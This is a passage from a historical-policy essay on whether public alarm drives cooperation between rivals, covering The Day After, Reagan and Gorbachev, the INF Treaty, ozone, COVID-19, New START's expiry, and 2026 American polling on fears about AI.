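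Powell's polls suggest that any effect on priorities was limited. In December, 60% of Americans worried "a lot" about nuclear war, one point more than in September. In a survey taken on 8 December, 18% named nuclear war as the country's most important concern, twice the year's average, but 52% named the economy. The polls differ, so the doubling is uncertain, though it fits Schofield and Pavelchak's result. The share of Americans who thought a nuclear war likely averaged about 40% in 1982 and 39% in 1983, then fell in the following years. Overpeck mentions a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters expected a nuclear war within a few years. That figure is far above the others, however, and Powell's averages combine questions with different wording.

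Americans may already have known the film's message. In a March 1982 poll, 53% said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war. Most lacked something useful to do. In ABC's televised discussion after the film, the host, Ted Koppel, twice asked Secretary of State George Shultz what ordinary citizens could do. Shultz first suggested supporting the president's policies and then avoided the question. When someone in the studio audience raised the freeze, another person asked whether everything in the film could still happen under one. It could, because a freeze left existing weapons in place. Sagan replied that a freeze would be a good first step.

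Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman's study of high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984, which Powell uses, helps explain why campaigners worried about discouraging people. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics, while those who thought that annihilation was likely and humanity would not survive were less interested. The two attitudes were unrelated, so additional frightening information does not necessarily increase the kind of worry associated with political interest. The study can't show whether these attitudes affected students' interest in politics, since students who already felt alienated might have been more inclined to expect the worst.

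### Reagan before and after the film

The film may have changed Reagan's mind even if it hardly affected public opinion. Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film's impact on Reagan, led to a "stark reversal" in his words and policy. The political scientist Beth Fischer made a similar case in her 1997 book *The Reagan Reversal*, which also emphasised Able Archer and a briefing on American nuclear war plans.

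Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 10 October, almost six weeks before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called it very effective and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", which he already believed. When some of his advisers wanted to offer Moscow a new proposal on missiles, he dismissed the idea in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 12 October as "lousy negotiating strategy". He thought it was the Soviet Union's turn to make an offer.

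Gizmodo notes that Reagan mentioned *The Day After* in two diary entries and took it as support for his existing policy. In the second, on 18 November, he wrote that the film showed why the government must keep doing what it was doing. The same entry records his war-plan briefing, which he found sobering. In a passage more relevant to the theory that leaders' fear matters, he wrote that the Soviet leaders seemed so afraid of being attacked that the United States ought to tell them it had no intention of attacking. He did not connect this thought to the film or to Able Archer.

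In a speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan said that reducing the risk of war was his first priority and that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Ten months earlier he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding that they all cared about their children and their work. The passage resembles the Russell-Einstein Manifesto's appeal to people as members of a species. But he also defended his military build-up and made no new arms proposal.

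The speech had several causes besides the events of the autumn. Shultz had been pressing for more contact with Moscow since early 1983, and he took the Soviet ambassador to see Reagan that February. Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, had been working on a negotiating strategy for months. Reagan also felt he could negotiate now that his military build-up was under way and the missiles were in Europe. And he was about to run for re-election in a country where most people worried a lot about nuclear war.

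Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons since at least 1976, when he told the Republican convention that the missiles on both sides could destroy the civilised world within minutes. In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against missiles, in the hope of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He first used his best-known line on the subject, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, in a radio address in April 1982. In the same address he told people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them. The freeze movement is therefore more likely than the film to have influenced his language, since he was answering it directly.

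Nobody has found a document from the time in which Reagan changed a policy because of The Day After, and Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. Powell repeats a popular story that Reagan later sent Meyer a telegram saying the film had played a part in his arms agreement with Gorbachev, but Meyer said in 2010 that there was no such telegram and that the words came from a friend's letter.

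### Gorbachev, Chernobyl and Reykjavik

The kinder tone produced little for more than a year. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov was dying when Reagan gave his speech, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also ill. The two governments returned to arms talks in March 1985, the same month that Mikhail Gorbachev took power at 54.

Gorbachev met Reagan in Geneva that November. They jointly endorsed Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, but agreed on no limits. In a private conversation, Reagan told Gorbachev that an attack by aliens would unite the peoples of the world, two years before he used the idea at the United Nations. Gorbachev joked in a 1987 speech that he would not dispute the hypothesis but thought it was too early to worry about such an invasion. In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials took this for propaganda,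 although it included removing both sides' medium-range missiles from Europe.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The government struggled to deal with the radiation from one damaged reactor, and in May Gorbachev said on television that the accident showed what an abyss would open if there were a nuclear war. Twenty years later he wrote that Chernobyl had opened his eyes like nothing else. He had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the accident, so it can't have given him the idea. It could still have made the danger more vivid to him and strengthened his position against generals who thought the country could fight a nuclear war.

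Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. He also dropped the old Soviet demand to count British and French weapons. Later in the talks, they told each other they were willing to abolish all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's one condition was that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused but offered to share the finished technology. Gorbachev said he could not take this offer seriously because the Americans would not even share milking machines.

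The Highland County Press reports that the final session lasted two hours and forty-five minutes and that American notetakers carefully recorded it. The best-known lines came as Reagan and Gorbachev parted. In Miller Center's *Does 'The Brink of War' ring true?*, Kenneth Adelman, then head of the American arms control agency, recalls Gorbachev saying he did not know what else they could have done, and Reagan answering, "You could have said yes." Adelman remembers Reagan hopping around afterwards, "mad as could be."

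Reykjavik offers the strongest evidence both for and against the argument that shared fear produces cooperation. Reagan and Gorbachev both feared nuclear war, and they told each other that they wanted to get rid of the weapons, in private talks where they had no audience to impress. They still left without an agreement, because they disagreed about missile defence. Reagan saw it as insurance in case someone cheated, while Gorbachev thought it could protect the United States while it struck first, or at least force him into another expensive competition. This is the security dilemma described earlier, and it arose from the same danger that both men wanted to escape.

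In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on settling everything together and offered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles. Scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could counter SDI cheaply, and Evangelista has traced their contacts with American colleagues. In July he agreed to give up the missiles in Soviet Asia as well. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

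The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors visited bases, watched missiles being destroyed and checked what left a factory in each country. Khrushchev had refused much more limited inspections in 1963. But the destroyed missiles had carried less than 5% of the world's nuclear warheads, and both countries could still destroy each other many times over.

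### Why the governments agreed

Public pressure explains part of the treaty's content better than its timing. When Reagan opened talks on medium-range missiles in November 1981, he offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all of its own. European protesters and some politicians had been asking for a similar "zero" outcome, and European governments needed an offer that would respond to the protesters. Some American officials who supported the offer, including Richard Perle at the Defense Department, expected Moscow to reject it.

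Once Gorbachev accepted the zero offer, it was hard to withdraw. Some Western European leaders privately disliked losing the missiles, and American conservatives attacked the treaty, but they had spent years citing the offer to defend deployment. The protesters thus influenced an agreement that governments signed four years after the biggest marches, when the protests had subsided. This fits Knopf's finding that protest matters most at the beginning of arms talks, though it is unusual in that protesters also helped shape the terms. Protest can't explain why Moscow rejected the offer in 1981 and accepted it in 1987.

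Supporters of Reagan's military policy counter that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only because NATO had deployed its own. Soviet records give this argument some support. As he prepared for Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told colleagues that the Pershings were like a pistol held to the Soviet Union's head, according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev. To get those missiles removed, Moscow needed something to offer in exchange. If the marchers had stopped the deployment in 1983, Moscow would have had less reason to destroy the SS-20s.

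But for more than a year after the Pershings arrived in 1983, the result was a Soviet walkout from arms talks and more Soviet missiles in Eastern Europe. Andropov and Chernenko faced the same military pressure as Gorbachev and made no such deal. The pressure seems to have helped once Moscow had a leader who wanted to bargain.

Economic weakness has a similar limitation as an explanation. In Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev also warns that if the Soviet Union refused to compromise, it would be drawn into an arms race that it would lose because it was already at its limit. He was speaking privately to officials, so this is strong evidence of a motive. Yet the Soviet economy was in trouble before he took power, and medium-range missiles were such a small part of military spending that destroying them saved little. The treaty makes more economic sense as a step towards better relations and lower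 military spending in general. That strategy depended on what Gorbachev called "new thinking", the belief that neither superpower could be safe while the other felt threatened, and his predecessors had not held that belief.

Reagan's and Gorbachev's fear of nuclear war is well documented, and the notes from Reykjavik are the strongest evidence that they meant what they said in public. But fear led Reagan to pursue missile defence as well as negotiation, and his insistence on SDI delayed the agreement. Gorbachev's fear is harder to separate from his economic reasons. He said in 2000 that studies of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act, and he later stressed Chernobyl in the same way. These recollections may be sincere, but by then he had good reason to remember acting for humanity rather than because his country was running out of money.

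Of these explanations, Gorbachev's change of policy best accounts for the timing, because he made most of the concessions and they followed his rise to power. The deployments gave the two sides something to trade, and the protests had led to the proposal they eventually agreed on. Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons made him willing to accept the bargain when many of his allies were not. A more cautious president might well have refused. The claim that *The Day After* led to the treaty has the least support, as it rests mainly on the order of events and a telegram that never existed.

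### The end of the treaty

The treaty lasted almost 32 years. Its inspections ended as planned in 2001, after the banned missiles had been destroyed. In 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles, which Washington denied. Because the treaty's inspections had ended, neither side could use them to settle the dispute.

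In October 2018 President Trump announced that he would withdraw the United States from the INF Treaty. He cited the Russian missile and China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kinds it banned. NATO governments agreed that Russia had broken the treaty, although several had wanted to save it. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Far fewer Europeans marched in protest than in 1983. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its own promise not to deploy such missiles first.

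## When public alarm came before agreements, and when it did not

The table lists thirteen cases, including agreements that few people demanded and times when the public was alarmed but governments failed to agree. People who put their hopes in public alarm usually cite the test ban of 1963 and the INF Treaty, which both followed years of protest, but looking only at treaties would leave out the times when alarm achieved nothing. The table's ratings of alarm are rough, because pollsters rarely repeated a question across decades and few leaders left a reliable record of what they feared.

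| Case | Public alarm beforehand | Leaders' alarm | Did the main rivals join? | What it limited | How parties checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nearly everyone aware, few greatly worried | Mixed in Washington, unclear in Moscow | No | Nothing | Plan for international ownership of dangerous plants |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | High about fallout | High after the missile crisis | US, USSR and Britain, but not France or China | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Each country's own monitoring |
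| Smallpox eradication, 1967–80 | Low in both superpowers | Low | Yes | A disease, not a weapon | International teams searching for cases |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Low | High about new nuclear states | US and USSR; China and France in 1992 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Inspectors in states without the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low about germ weapons, higher about chemical ones | Low | Yes, but the USSR cheated | All biological weapons | No inspections |
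| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Local, around missile-defence sites | Moderate | US and USSR | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | High in 1981–83, lower by 1987 | High | US and USSR | Medium-range missiles on land | On-site inspections |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | High in the US, lower in much of Europe | Moderate | US and USSR; China in 1991 | Chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports and air measurements |
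| Landmine ban, 1997 | High in many Western countries | Low in the major military powers | No | Anti-personnel mines, for members | National reports |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | High awareness, low salience | Mixed | Yes, but the US has left twice | No binding cap on emissions | National reports that experts review |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Low | Low in the nuclear states | No | All nuclear weapons, for members | Inspectors in member states |
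| COVID-19, 2020–21 | Very high | High | No joint US–China response | Nothing | A UN health mission with limited data |
| Replacing New START, 2026 | Wide support for limits, little protest | Mixed | No | Nothing | None |

In seven of these cases, the main rivals reached a substantial agreement. Public alarm was high before three of the agreements and low or local before the other four, so rivals can evidently cooperate without widespread alarm. Alarm was also high during the landmine campaign and COVID-19, but it did not bring rivals together.

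The table can't show how much alarm raises the odds of an agreement, because it leaves out the years in which few people worried and rivals agreed on nothing. Suppose a century contains 20 years of alarm and 80 calm years, and alarm doubles the chance of an agreement from 5% to 10% a year. We would expect two agreements in the years of alarm and four in the calm years, so most agreements would come without alarm even though alarm doubled the chance of one.

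### Agreements that few people demanded

The superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after the fear of fallout had faded. Ireland had raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, and China's first nuclear test in October 1964 made it urgent. The main obstacle was an American plan for a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with multinational crews, which Moscow saw as a way to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Washington let the plan drop. By the end of 1966, the two governments had largely agreed on the treaty's central clauses, even though American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

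The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons but committed them to pursue disarmament talks "in good faith". The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. As with the test ban, one fear in Washington and Moscow was that other countries would get the bomb. This time those countries accepted most of the restrictions, so the treaty is a weak precedent for an agreement in which two rivals must restrain themselves.

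The Biological Weapons Convention did require the superpowers to give something up. In the late 1960s Americans were angrier about chemical weapons than biological ones. Thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas, and people objected to trains carrying old chemical munitions across the country. The protests gave President Nixon a reason to review both kinds of weapon. His advisers concluded that biological weapons were unpredictable and added little for a country with nuclear weapons, but might give a poor country a cheap substitute for the bomb. They reasoned that the United States would lose little by giving them up, and that its example might discourage others from acquiring them.

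The Soviet Union at first wanted one treaty to cover both biological and chemical weapons, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action against itself. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the real cause until 1992. Low public attention may have made the convention easier to agree on, since nobody pressed the negotiators on how they would detect cheating.

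Protest had a clearer effect on missile defence. In 1967 the United States announced Sentinel, a network of nuclear-armed interceptor missiles to protect American cities. The army chose sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities, and residents discovered that it planned to keep nuclear warheads in their suburbs. They feared an accident or a Soviet attack on the sites. Local scientists gave them technical arguments, and members of Congress who had paid little attention to missile defence began to oppose it.

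In March 1969 Nixon moved the planned defences away from the cities to remote missile fields. That August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop the new system, and the vice president cast the deciding vote. Congress was now unlikely to fund a nationwide defence, so Nixon gave up less by agreeing in a treaty not to build one. He could still bargain with the smaller system.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, later reduced to one. SALT I, signed the same day, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side used its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's. Neither agreement needed inspectors, because satellites can count missile silos and large radars. They can't count the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I didn't limit those. Both countries fitted missiles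 with several warheads each and added thousands of warheads over the following decade.

The protests against Sentinel helped bring about an arms agreement, although most residents just wanted the interceptors placed elsewhere. A campaign against AI data centres could conceivably work in the same way, by making it easier for a government to match a rival's concession, but local opponents may be satisfied once a project moves.

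These agreements drew little public alarm, and in each the superpowers gave up weapons they doubted were useful, shifted the burden to others, or limited things they could see from space. The table includes no agreement reached with so little alarm where a government badly wanted the capability and its rival could not watch it. The INF Treaty, the only agreement there in which rivals accepted each other's inspectors, needed much more political effort.

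### Smallpox as a disease and as a weapon

In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The United States had not had a case since 1949. Both superpowers still vaccinated their own people in case travellers brought the disease in, and eradication would let them stop.

The smallpox campaign made slow progress until 1967, when the disease was still killing roughly two million people a year. The WHO then increased its efforts under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine during the programme, and the United States supplied money and specialists. Health workers learned that they could find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate the people around it instead of vaccinating everyone. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated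 in 1980.

Smallpox resembles the asteroid in the earlier comparison because neither superpower gained from the disease, and one country's vaccination programme did not make the other less safe. The two governments did not have to be friends, or even frightened, to cooperate. They worked through an international body on a practical task with a clear target and a way of knowing when they had reached it.

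Meanwhile, the Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet germ-weapons programme who later emigrated to the United States, said the programme had stockpiled tons of the virus. His figures are hard to check, but there is little doubt that the programme existed. Soviet doctors worked with Americans to eradicate the disease, but this cooperation did not stop the Soviet military from preparing to use it as a weapon.

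### Ozone

Public alarm about the ozone layer began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. Nobody had yet measured any loss. Less ozone would let through more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer, which people could easily imagine getting. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. Britain and France, whose companies also made CFCs, were more reluctant to act.

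In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The Soviet Union joined after obtaining a clause that allowed for factories already in its five-year plan.

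Public alarm probably helped, especially in the United States, which pressed the others for strict limits. But governments also had unusually favourable incentives. The American chemical company DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. American officials estimated that the health benefits would far exceed the costs even if other countries did little. In the payoff example above, this would make restraint close to the best choice whatever the others did.

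The protocol also changed the incentives of countries that might stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products that contained them. A country outside the treaty would lose more customers with each new member. In 1990 richer countries agreed to pay poorer ones for the extra cost of switching away from CFCs, and China joined the next year. Economists such as Barrett give these provisions much of the credit, because they made it costly to benefit from other countries' restraint without joining.

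Cheating is also harder to hide because instruments can detect banned gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. No comparable instrument can detect from a distance what a government is doing inside a laboratory.

### Climate change and COVID-19

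Climate change has fewer of these advantages. People have known about it for decades, and many consider it a serious danger, but fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy and cost far more to replace than spray-can gases. Uchaev and Kvartalnov conclude that the many attempts to have climate change treated as a threat to humanity's survival have all failed.

The United States and China cooperated on climate change for a time. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national targets together, which helped bring about the Paris Agreement a year later. The agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. China suspended climate talks with Washington in August 2022 because the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, had visited Taiwan. Beijing thus withheld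 cooperation against a common danger to punish the United States over something else. That made sense only if Beijing thought Washington wanted the talks more than China did, or if it valued the protest over Taiwan more than the talks.

Rivalry may have done as much for the climate as cooperation has. China built enormous factories for solar panels and batteries, partly to dominate industries it considered important, and their output made clean energy much cheaper worldwide. Such competition would be less desirable if the product were dangerous.

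COVID-19 is a harder case for the argument. Almost everyone knew of the danger, many people were frightened, and neither the United States nor China wanted the virus to spread. Chinese scientists published its genome in January 2020, and researchers around the world used it to design tests and vaccines. The two governments still blamed each other. President Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army had brought it to Wuhan. In July 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave the WHO, which Trump accused of favouring China.

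Pew Research Center surveys found that 73% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in summer 2020, up from 47% in 2018. The figure had already reached 60% in 2019, during the trade war, so the pandemic explains only part of the change. But the pandemic didn't make Americans see the Chinese as fellow victims. Lerner and colleagues' experiments on fear and anger suggest that this was partly because people had someone to blame. In 2014, American and Chinese teams had worked alongside each other in West Africa against Ebola, an outbreak for which neither government was responsible.

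Each of the two governments could also do much on its own to protect its people, by closing borders and buying vaccines. Rivals may cooperate against a danger only if each believes it can't escape alone. After an AI accident, too, governments might try national defences before joint ones.

Greminger cites disease as one precedent for cooperation on AI. Smallpox supports his case, but COVID-19 is evidence against it. He also mentions recent UN agreements on cybercrime and the oceans, neither of which requires rival powers to give up a weapon.

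### Bans without the major powers

Some campaigns won treaties by proceeding without the major military powers. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They publicised how civilians, many of them children, lost limbs to mines long after wars had ended. Diana, Princess of Wales, drew great attention to the issue when she walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, had already invited governments to write a treaty outside the UN's usual disarmament forum, where any member could block a decision.

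The United States wanted an exception for its mines in Korea. The other negotiators refused, and 122 governments signed a complete ban in December 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. If the negotiators had insisted on including all three, they would probably have had a much weaker treaty or none.

The ban affected some countries that never joined. Trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them after 1991. But rivals facing each other across a dangerous border were the least willing to give up mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty. They still knew what mines do to civilians, but they had come to fear Russia more. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

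The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons followed a similar strategy, working mostly through diplomats and three international conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, rather than through mass marches. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make the weapons shameful to own. That would take longer than frightening rivals into a bargain, and a campaign can win such a treaty without changing how the rivals behave.

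### Do disasters bring enemies together?

Tension between rivals can cause both protests and arms talks, so protests that come before talks may not have caused them. Earthquakes happen regardless of tension, so comparing what rivals do before and after one can help show whether the disaster changed their behavior.

The most hopeful example comes from 1999, when an earthquake in Turkey killed more than 17,000 people and a smaller one struck Athens three weeks later. Greece and Turkey sent each other rescue teams, and many of their citizens offered blood and money. That December, Greece dropped its objections to Turkey becoming a candidate for the European Union. But the two foreign ministers had begun talks before the first earthquake, so public sympathy sped up a process that was already under way.

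*Avalanches and Olive Branches* (Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski, 2011) compares Greece and Turkey with India and Pakistan. It argues that when people express compassion for the other side, leaders who stay hostile suffer politically. Routine violence, including violence between religious communities, discourages this compassion, which helps explain why earthquakes improved relations less between India and Pakistan than between Greece and Turkey. After the Kashmir earthquake of 2005, which killed more than 70,000 people, India and Pakistan opened crossing points on their disputed border. But Pakistan would accept Indian helicopters only without Indian crews, and India refused to send them without crews.

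In a broader study, *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) analysed rival states from 1900 to 2010 and found that sudden disasters shortened the time between their military disputes. They think that leaders who handle a disaster badly pick fights abroad to distract the public. This happened most often when a country had serious unrest at home and several rivals. Disputes might also come sooner because rivals take advantage of a weakened neighbour.

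These findings partly agree, since both connect bad outcomes with violence or unrest at home. Results also depend on what researchers measure. Studies of trade and diplomatic ties have found some improvement between former rivals after serious disasters, but two states could well trade more while still clashing at their border.

In *Rise or Recede?*, Ide (2023) followed 21 armed conflicts through major climate-related disasters. Six escalated, seven became less intense and eight did not change. Most were wars between a government and rebels, so they provide little evidence about rival states, but the near-even split is a reason not to generalise from one famous earthquake. According to Disaster Diplomacy, a research website associated with the scholar Ilan Kelman, disasters can speed up diplomacy for weeks or months if it already had some other basis, such as trade links or secret talks.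 Over years, leadership changes and old distrust matter more.

Earthquakes are an imperfect model for an existential threat. They usually strike one country much harder than another, states cannot prevent them through restraint, and sending rescue teams is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon. These differences leave it unclear how rivals would respond to a common danger from AI, but the last suggests that restraint would be harder to obtain than sympathy.

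### Alarm from events and alarm from arguments

A visible event can frighten people who would never read a scientific paper. It can also show both governments at once that the danger is real and that the other has noticed it, which rivals in a stag hunt need to know. Chernobyl had this effect in April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries signed conventions on warning each other of nuclear accidents and helping afterwards.

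The conventions adopted after the Chernobyl accident came very quickly by diplomatic standards, but they covered communication and aid, which required little of states, and placed no limits on reactors or weapons. After such events, states tend to address the harm that people saw. Fallout from nuclear tests led to a ban on the tests that caused it, but weapons development continued with underground tests. The sharp fall in Antarctic ozone led to limits on the right chemicals because the same chemicals caused both the visible harm and the underlying danger.

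Someone is often responsible for an alarming event, or at least suspected of causing it, as with the attack on the Korean airliner and COVID-19. The bombing of Hiroshima convinced people around the world that atomic weapons were terrible, but it also persuaded Stalin that he needed them.

Argument alone has persuaded smaller audiences. The NPT depended largely on forecasts of how many countries might soon have the bomb, and the ABM Treaty on a theory about how defences could provoke a first strike, but few voters studied either. Molina and Rowland's calculation did persuade a large public before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer, but people could easily act on it by buying a different deodorant. This fits research on fear appeals, which finds that warnings are more persuasive when people can do something about the threat.

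Thirteen cases are too few to establish a rule, and in several both argument and public alarm contributed to the agreement. The cases suggest that officials will sometimes act on argument alone if they have to give up little, while the public usually becomes alarmed only about something people can see or imagine happening to their own families. This is a problem for existential threats, because nobody can learn from the full disaster afterwards. Campaigners have to hope for a smaller accident that frightens people without making them look for someone to blame, or persuade governments with evidence from tests and near misses.

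### Nuclear limits after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had restricted each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On-site inspections to verify compliance had stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

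In September 2025 President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's main limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. Either side can abandon this informal restraint without notice, and each must monitor the other's compliance mostly by satellite.

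American officials wanted a treaty that also covered Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, which the Los Angeles Times puts at more than 600 warheads, up from about 200 in 2020. China refused to take part, saying the two larger powers must make cuts first. Three rivals find it harder than two to agree on limits that put none of them at a disadvantage. If the United States is held equal to Russia, it still faces China's arsenal as well, while an equal limit for all three would require either enormous American and Russian cuts or a Chinese build-up.

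In January 2026 YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for two organisations that support arms control, and found that most wanted limits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 91% favoured a new agreement with Russia to maintain or reduce the limits, 87% wanted to accept Putin's offer, and 72% thought that removing all limits would make the country less secure. Even among Trump voters, 85% supported accepting the offer. A 2024 YouGov survey, cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race*, found that 63% of Americans thought nuclear weapons made the world more dangerous.

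These figures are at least as high as support for the freeze in 1982, but no movement of similar size formed. In the January poll, 54% of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured a deal, while 41% said it would make no difference. But this is easy to say in a survey about nuclear weapons, and the poll did not ask how the issue compared with prices or health care. Trump could let the treaty expire with little reason to fear losing votes.

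When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they acknowledged the danger by repeating Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their declaration set out no steps towards limits, although Xi left out China's usual demand that the others cut first. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

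In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the declaration useful but far from enough. He points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear discussions since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. In 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine, the five governments endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war and added a wish for a world without nuclear weapons.

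The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that some more modest arrangements have survived, with the United States and Russia still carrying out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War. It suggests starting with an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily warned the United States before two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. A later step could be a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it fills every launcher it has, and could accept it without giving up anything it now plans to build. Without inspections, though, the others would have to take China's compliance partly on trust.

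## Public alarm about AI and its effect on national policy

In September 2026 nearly three-quarters of Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the November midterm elections, the economy mattered most to voters, and candidates who campaigned on AI mostly talked about data centres.

### How many Americans are worried, and about what

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not. The 73% may include people who think such a threat is very unlikely, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably be somewhat concerned.

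The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. It is hard to know how worried the 17% were, since people can give high odds of a disaster without worrying much about it, as Americans did with nuclear war in the 1980s.

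More people fear humans misusing AI than fear AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried about both, but more worried about misuse.

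Fear of misuse and fear of losing control of AI can lead to different policies. Someone who fears what China or a terrorist group will do with AI may want their own country to have the strongest systems. Someone who fears that AI will escape control has as much reason to worry about an American system as a Chinese one. So fear of misuse, the more common of the two, fits the view of AI as a danger to the nation better than the view of it as a danger to humanity, although people who worry about misuse may be thinking of criminals, AI companies or their own government.

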